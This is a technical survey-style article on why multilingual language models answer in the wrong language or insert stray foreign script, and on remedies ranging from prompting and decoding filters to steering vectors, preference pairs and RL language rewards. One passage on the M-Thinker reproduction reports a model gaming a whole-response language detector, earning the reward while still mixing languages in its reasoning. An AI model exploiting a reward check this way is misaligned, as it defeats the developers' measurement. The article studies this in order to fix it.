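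DictaLM 2.0 sometimes switched languages despite balanced data, and its successor had a more specific version of the fault. *Dicta-LM 3.0* describes a preference set that began with 150,000 English pairs and their Hebrew translations. During testing, the developers found that when a tool, such as a web search, returned a long text in a different language from the user's prompt, the model continued in the language of that text. A user could ask a question in Hebrew and get an answer in English because the search had found English pages.

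Equal numbers of Hebrew and English pairs don't address this, because the model could handle ordinary prompts in both languages and still follow the language of the last long text it read. The developers needed examples of the particular situation. They made them as follows:

1. Take a conversation in which a tool has just returned its result.
2. Add the sentence "Make sure your final response is in Hebrew", or the same with "English", after the result.
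3. Sample an answer from the model.
4. Delete the added sentence before using the answer in a preference pair.

The report doesn't specify whether the sentence produced the chosen answer or the rejected one, but the method works either way. If the sentence stayed in a pair with a chosen Hebrew answer, the model would only learn to follow an explicit request.

These pairs and a set about the model's identity made up "a few thousand" of the dataset's 260,000 examples. For the versions that reason before answering, DPO used only these two sets, for 30 training steps of 144 examples each.

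The developers don't report how often the models switched languages before or after this training, and none of their five Hebrew chat tests involves a search tool, so the effect is unknown. Each training example, including the question, the tool's result and the answer, was also limited to 4,096 tokens. The finished models can process 65,000 tokens, and a search can return far more text than the training examples contained.

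### How the remedy could overcorrect

Training overcorrects if it stops a model from using one wrong language but makes it choose the other too often. Preference pairs that always reward the prompt's dominant language can cause this. In a mixed question, the language of the grammar is usually also the language of the request and of most of the words, so the model can't learn from such pairs which of the three to follow. The difference matters for edits, questions about a passage and search results.

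Suppose an Arabic–English model is given Arabic instructions to edit English drafts, and correctly returns 90% of them in English. Training on ordinary Arabic and English questions then adds 3 to the log-odds of answering in the language of the request. If that change applies fully to edits, the odds of an English result fall from 9:1 to about 0.45:1, and the model returns only 31% of the drafts in English. Checking the training data would not reveal the problem, because every pair in it was correct.

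The pairs therefore need to include cases where the simple rules fail:

- **The same text with different tasks.** One Arabic instruction asks the model to improve an English draft, and another asks it to explain the draft. The chosen answer is in English for the first and Arabic for the second. Since the draft is identical, the model has to use the task to tell them apart.
- **Explicit requests.** If an Arabic prompt asks for a translation into English or an answer in English, the chosen answer is in English.
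- **Changes of language within a conversation.** When the user starts writing in English, the chosen answer is in English. When an Arabic-speaking user only pastes in English text, or a tool returns some, the answer to the user's question stays in Arabic.
- **Legitimate foreign words.** Some chosen Arabic answers keep names and technical terms in Latin letters, so that the model doesn't learn to avoid them.

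Each type needs a counterpart with the two languages reversed, for the same reason that ordinary mismatched-language pairs should include both directions. Prompts are better left out if native speakers disagree about which language the answer should use, since training on them would reward one reading over another that users find equally natural.

Nobody has published a test of such a mixture or of how many examples each type needs. *A Two-Way Street* (2026), a survey of research on mixed-language text and speech, notes that most studies measure the effects of mixed input and few directly test mixed training.

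Developers should also score each type of prompt separately. The average of the six CS-DPO pass rates rose from 68.7% before training to 73.1% after, even though the pass rate for English instructions with Korean text fell.

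## When is another remedy better?

Training on mismatched-language pairs requires a dataset of them, access to the model's weights, and a training run that may harm the model's other abilities. Businesses that use a model through another company's API often can't do this, and developers who can train the model may not need to. The choice of remedy depends mostly on whether the model writes whole answers in the wrong language or puts stray words into otherwise fine answers, because many remedies work much better on one of these faults than on the other.

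| Remedy | What it takes | Whole answers in the wrong language | Stray foreign words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the language in the prompt | One sentence | Usually works | Little effect |
| Less random sampling | Control of the sampling settings | Little effect | Helps some models |
| Adding a "language vector" to the internal state | The weights and some text in each language | Helps, but can lower accuracy | Less clear |
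| Raising the scores of tokens in the right script | Access to token scores | Helps if the scripts differ | Helps if the scripts differ |
| Masking tokens in the wrong script | The weights and a small extra network | Probably little effect | Works well if the scripts differ |
| SFT on multilingual answers | The weights and good answers | Works well | Depends on the answers |
| Preference pairs | The weights and suitable pairs | Helps, though SFT may help more | Mixed results |
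| A language reward in reinforcement learning | The weights, a language detector and many sampled answers | Little direct evidence | Depends on the detector |

### Prompts and sampling settings

A sentence in the prompt that names the desired language can greatly reduce wrong-language answers. In *Language-Aware Token Boosting*, Llama 3 8B Instruct summarised news articles in eight languages, with each prompt written in the language required for the summary. On average, 90.8% of the summaries were in the wrong language. When the prompt also named the language, the average fell to 6.5%, although the rate for Korean was still 27.3%. A company whose product serves one language can put such a sentence in the system prompt and may need nothing else. A product that serves several languages needs a more general rule, such as "answer in the user's language", and the tests on mixed questions showed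 that explaining a rule helps some models but harms others.

Prompts do much less about stray characters. *Language Confusion Gate* tested models on translating English sentences into Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai, so the expected language was clear, yet 4.5% of Qwen3-8B's translations contained Chinese or Japanese characters. The rate only fell to 4.2% when the prompt explained language confusion and included a Korean sentence containing the English word "yard", along with a corrected version.

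In 2024, Marchisio and colleagues tried several simple remedies on Command R. Five worked examples, each a question with its answer, raised the base model's monolingual line-level pass rate from 86.2% to 99.0%. But when they gave the chat model a single example, as an earlier exchange in a different language from the one they wanted, its monolingual pass rate fell from 98.6% to 68.3%. On English prompts that asked for an answer in another language, the same kind of example raised the pass rate from 68.1% to 82.9%. Worked examples therefore suit base models, but they can make a chat model answer in the wrong language more often.

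Lowering Command R's temperature mainly reduced stray words. Marchisio and colleagues also tried beam search, which extends several partial answers in parallel and returns the most probable one. Extending ten partial answers instead of one raised the monolingual word-level pass rate from 97.8% to 99.0%. But it lowered the line-level pass rate from 74.1% to 68.4% on English prompts that asked for another language, and it took more computation.

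Removing all randomness from token selection doesn't help when the most likely token is in the wrong language. Qwen3-8B still put Chinese or Japanese characters into 4.2% of its translations when it always took the most likely token.

### Steering with a language vector

Anyone who has a model's weights can also change its internal state while it writes. Yunfan, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Language Confusion through Inference-time Intervention*, proposed a method called language-sensitive intervention (LSI). It aims to reproduce the effect of a worked example without using up space in the prompt. For Arabic, it works as follows:

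1. A simple classifier learns to recognise the language of a text from the model's internal state. The components of the state that matter most for recognising Arabic form a mask, $M$.
2. The model processes $K$ Arabic prompts twice, once alone and once with a worked example. This gives two states for each prompt, $h_k$ and $h_k^{+}$.
3. The average difference between the two, restricted to the components in the mask, is the language vector $r$. Each layer has its own.
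4. While the model writes, a program adds the vector to the current state $h$, with a strength $\gamma$ that the developer sets.

$$r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} M \odot \bigl(h_k^{+} - h_k\bigr), \qquad \hat{h} = h + \gamma\, r$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that the mask multiplies the state component by component, so components outside it stay unchanged.

Yunfan and colleagues report that LSI effectively reduces language confusion. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* later compared LSI with a newer method and found that LSI did reduce confusion but substantially lowered task performance, such as the accuracy of answers to questions. The researchers suspect this happens because changing only some components produces states unlike those that later layers normally receive. They also point out that every vector depends on the classifier, so adding a language requires retraining the classifier and recomputing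 the vectors for all the other languages.

Their own method, ReCoVeR, needs no classifier. It runs the model on the same sentences in many languages and averages the internal states for each language. It then subtracts the average over all languages, which should remove the shared content and leave what is specific to each language. If the user writes in French but wants German, the program adds the German vector and subtracts the French one:

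$$\hat{h} = h + \alpha\,\frac{r_{\text{German}} - r_{\text{French}}}{\lVert r_{\text{German}} - r_{\text{French}}\rVert}$$

In tests on three small open models and 18 languages, this method reduced language confusion and largely preserved task performance. *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) applies a related method to the same problem. The neuron editing by Nie and colleagues also changes the model's internal activity without retraining it.

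Steering corrects a model that fails to write in a known language, but it doesn't determine which language the user expects. If the user has picked a language in a menu, a steering program can use that. But a program that relies on the language of the latest message would steer towards Arabic when a user asks in Arabic for edits to an English draft.

### Raising the scores of the right tokens

Language-aware token boosting (LATB) changes only the scores that determine the model's token probabilities, not its internal state. A program lists every token written wholly in the target language's script, along with numbers, special characters and the token that ends an answer. At each generation step, LATB adds a constant $\alpha$ to the scores of the listed tokens.

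This multiplies the odds of a listed token over an unlisted one by $e^{\alpha}$. If $m$ and $n$ are both on the list, with scores $v_m$ and $v_n$, their relative probabilities stay the same:

$$\frac{p'_m}{p'_n} = \frac{e^{v_m+\alpha}}{e^{v_n+\alpha}} = \frac{e^{v_m}}{e^{v_n}} = \frac{p_m}{p_n}$$

Suppose that at some point Arabic tokens have a total probability of 30% and English tokens 70%. With $\alpha = 3$, the odds of Arabic grow 20-fold and its probability rises to about 90%, while the relative probabilities of the Arabic tokens stay the same.

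The same boost also suppresses foreign words that belong in the answer. If the model gives "WiFi" a probability of 90% and Arabic tokens 10%, boosting cuts "WiFi" to about 31%. An adaptive version is meant to prevent this by boosting only when the most likely listed token and the most likely unlisted one have similar probabilities. This would usually preserve "WiFi", but it would also preserve confident mistakes, such as a 90% probability of starting the whole answer in English.

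The table shows the percentage of summaries in the wrong language for five of the eight languages, and the average over all eight. "Multilingual SFT" is a version of Llama 3 8B that another developer fine-tuned on multilingual conversations.

| Language | Language not named | Language named | Multilingual SFT | LATB | Adaptive LATB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 98.3 | 5.6 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
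| Russian | 92.5 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Hindi | 98.5 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Korean | 99.6 | 27.3 | 12.4 | 10.4 | 11.5 |
| French | 40.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Average of eight | 90.8 | 6.5 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

The boosted runs probably also named the language in the prompt. French and English share the Latin script, so boosting alone could hardly have turned English summaries into French ones. If they did name it, boosting reduced the average from 6.5% to 1.4%, and the instruction accounted for most of the improvement. The summaries overlapped with human-written ones about as much as before, or slightly more. Plain boosting didn't slow the model down, but the adaptive version cut its speed by about a quarter.

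### Masking the wrong tokens

The Language Confusion Gate removes unsuitable tokens from the candidates instead of boosting suitable ones, and it doesn't need to be told the language. It sorts all tokens into four families: Chinese and Japanese, Latin script, symbols, and everything else, which includes Arabic, Hebrew and Korean. At each step, it works as follows:

1. A small network, the gate, takes the model's final internal state and predicts which families the next token may come from.
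2. If the sampler could draw a token from a family that the gate doesn't allow, the program masks that family.
3. Three rules limit the masking. The program never masks symbols or the "everything else" family, always allows the family of the previous word, and does nothing if none of the model's likely candidates belongs to an allowed family.

The researchers trained the gate on the model's own predictions and kept the model's weights frozen. For each position in about 78,000 training texts, they divided every token's score by the length of its stored vector, which removes the bias towards Chinese and Latin tokens described earlier. They then counted a family as allowed if it still had a token among the top candidates.

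The researchers tested the gate on sentences whose reference translations contain no Latin letters. The table gives the percentage of translations with at least one stray character before and after they applied the gate.

| Model | Chinese or Japanese characters | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.5 → 0.1 | 12.1 → 2.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.0 → 0.0 | 4.4 → 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.0 → 0.4 | 8.4 → 2.9 |
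| Gemma 3 12B | 0.2 → 0.1 | 1.0 → 0.5 |

Translation quality stayed the same or rose slightly. The researchers also compared the gate with ORPO training on pairs whose rejected answers contained artificial language errors. ORPO did about as well as the gate on Llama 3.1 8B but much worse on Qwen3-8B. It also lowered accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test, from 61.4% to 57.3% on Qwen3-8B and from 46.1% to 43.2% on Llama, while the gate left both scores nearly unchanged. This is fairly strong evidence that a filter can work better than preference pairs against stray characters.

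The gate's main drawback is that it blocks some legitimate foreign terms. It allowed the English in 86.7% of the translations where human annotators had judged Qwen3-8B's use of English natural. On sentences whose reference translations contain Latin letters, the gate reduced the share of Qwen3-8B's translations with any Latin letters from 46.3% to 25.9%, compared with 38.4% for the references. The researchers consider this acceptable, partly because Claude Sonnet 4 used Latin letters even less often, but it might not be acceptable for a technical support service, whose answers are full of product names.

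The gate probably does little to prevent whole answers in the wrong language, though the researchers didn't test this separately. If a model is about to answer an Arabic question in English, its top candidates are English words, and a gate trained on such candidates would tend to allow them. After the first English word, the rule about the previous word keeps Latin script available for the rest of the answer. The gate also can't stop a switch from Spanish to English or from Hebrew to Arabic, because the languages in each pair belong to the same family.

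### Rewarding the right language

In reinforcement learning, a language-consistency reward is the part of the total reward that depends on the language of the text. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) defines it as a share of words and adds it to the rewards for accuracy and other qualities:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{number of words}}$$

DeepSeek applied this reward to the model's reasoning, not to its final answers. To measure the effect, the company trained a smaller model, with seven billion parameters, both with and without the reward. The reward kept the language of the reasoning consistent throughout training, whereas the model trained without it mixed languages more and more. With the reward, scores were about the same on a maths test and slightly lower on a coding test. The experiment doesn't show whether rewarding the language of answers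 would affect scores similarly.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did reward the language of the output itself when they trained Qwen3-4B to translate between Tibetan and Chinese. Their main reward measured how close a translation was in meaning to a reference, using a model that represents both languages in the same way. Without a check on language, the model often wrote a mixture of Tibetan and Chinese, because a mixture can have the right meaning. The same weakness made English the default in the first version of Tran and colleagues' method.

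The researchers added a language reward of 1 for output in a single language and 0 for a mixture. It is added to a meaning reward worth up to 1.5, so a mixed translation can still score higher overall, even though they call the language reward a hard constraint. For example, a mixed translation with a meaning score of 0.9 would get 1.35 in total, while a wholly Tibetan one with a meaning score of 0.2 would get 1.30. Still, in two runs that otherwise used the same rewards, the average similarity to the reference was 0.62 with the language reward and 0.23 without it.

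A reward for answering in the right language is unreliable if the language detector it depends on misses mixed-language text. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model could satisfy a detector while still mixing languages. The paper reproduced M-Thinker, which combines two rewards. One depends on whether a detector labels the whole response as being in the question's language. In the other, a stronger model judges how well the reasoning matches reasoning in English. In one example, the model worked through a Thai maths problem in a mix of Thai, Chinese and English, and the detector labelled the text as Thai with a probability of over 99.99%.

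To see how widespread the mixing was, Wang and colleagues counted the responses that were both correct and sufficiently consistent in language. When they raised the required share of reasoning steps in the target language from 80% to 95%, M-Thinker's score fell from 38.2% to 22.9%. The score of a simpler method with a whole-response detector but no stronger judge fell only from 31.6% to 27.2%. The whole-response detector therefore did the most harm when another reward favoured English reasoning.

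Their remedy checks each line separately. A correct response gets a bonus of 0.1 if enough of its lines are in the target language, and the required share rises from 10% to 95% during training. Under the same stricter test, the score of a model trained this way fell only from 37.9% to 34.3%.

These figures all concern reasoning, which users may never see. But a detector that gives one label to a whole answer would have the same weakness, so developers who reward the language of answers should check each line or word. Strict checks also have problems, such as the shortened answers in Choo and colleagues' GRPO runs.

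### An order of diagnosis

No study has compared different orders for trying these remedies. The following order puts tests that take little time and compute before training that takes much more. It is a matter of judgement, but direct evidence supports some of its steps.

1. **Ask again and name the language.** As explained earlier, success shows that the model can write the language, but failure doesn't show that it can't. After a failure, the next check is whether the base model can write the language with a few worked examples. The instruction can also serve as a temporary fix. This step rests on good evidence from several models.

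2. **Count the preference pairs by three languages:** those of the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. Simply counting the pairs in each language can miss the stray pairs described earlier. Counting all three is a judgement based on the DPO formula. For Arabic prompts in an Arabic–English dataset, the possible combinations are:

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Direct effect on the choice of language |
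|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Arabic | None |
| Arabic | English | Favours Arabic |
| English | Arabic | Favours English, which is wrong unless the prompt calls for English |
| English | English | None under DPO alone, but an added SFT loss would favour English |

3. **Repair the data.** Developers should remove the pairs that wrongly favour English, or swap their two answers if the Arabic one is good enough. The results of Tran and colleagues support this. The fine-tuning examples need the same check, since a small share of multilingual SFT data made a large difference in the Command R experiment. The evidence for balancing the number of preference pairs is weaker.

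4. **Test again, then treat what remains.** If whole answers are still in the wrong language, or the fault appears only in one situation, such as after a web search, targeted pairs are a reasonable choice. Experiments show that such pairs can change the language of answers, but leaving them until after the repair is a judgement, based on the fact that they would otherwise have to outweigh the faulty pairs. If only stray characters from another script remain, the evidence favours a decoding filter. Before using one, developers should run it on answers that need foreign names and technical terms, and count how many it removes.
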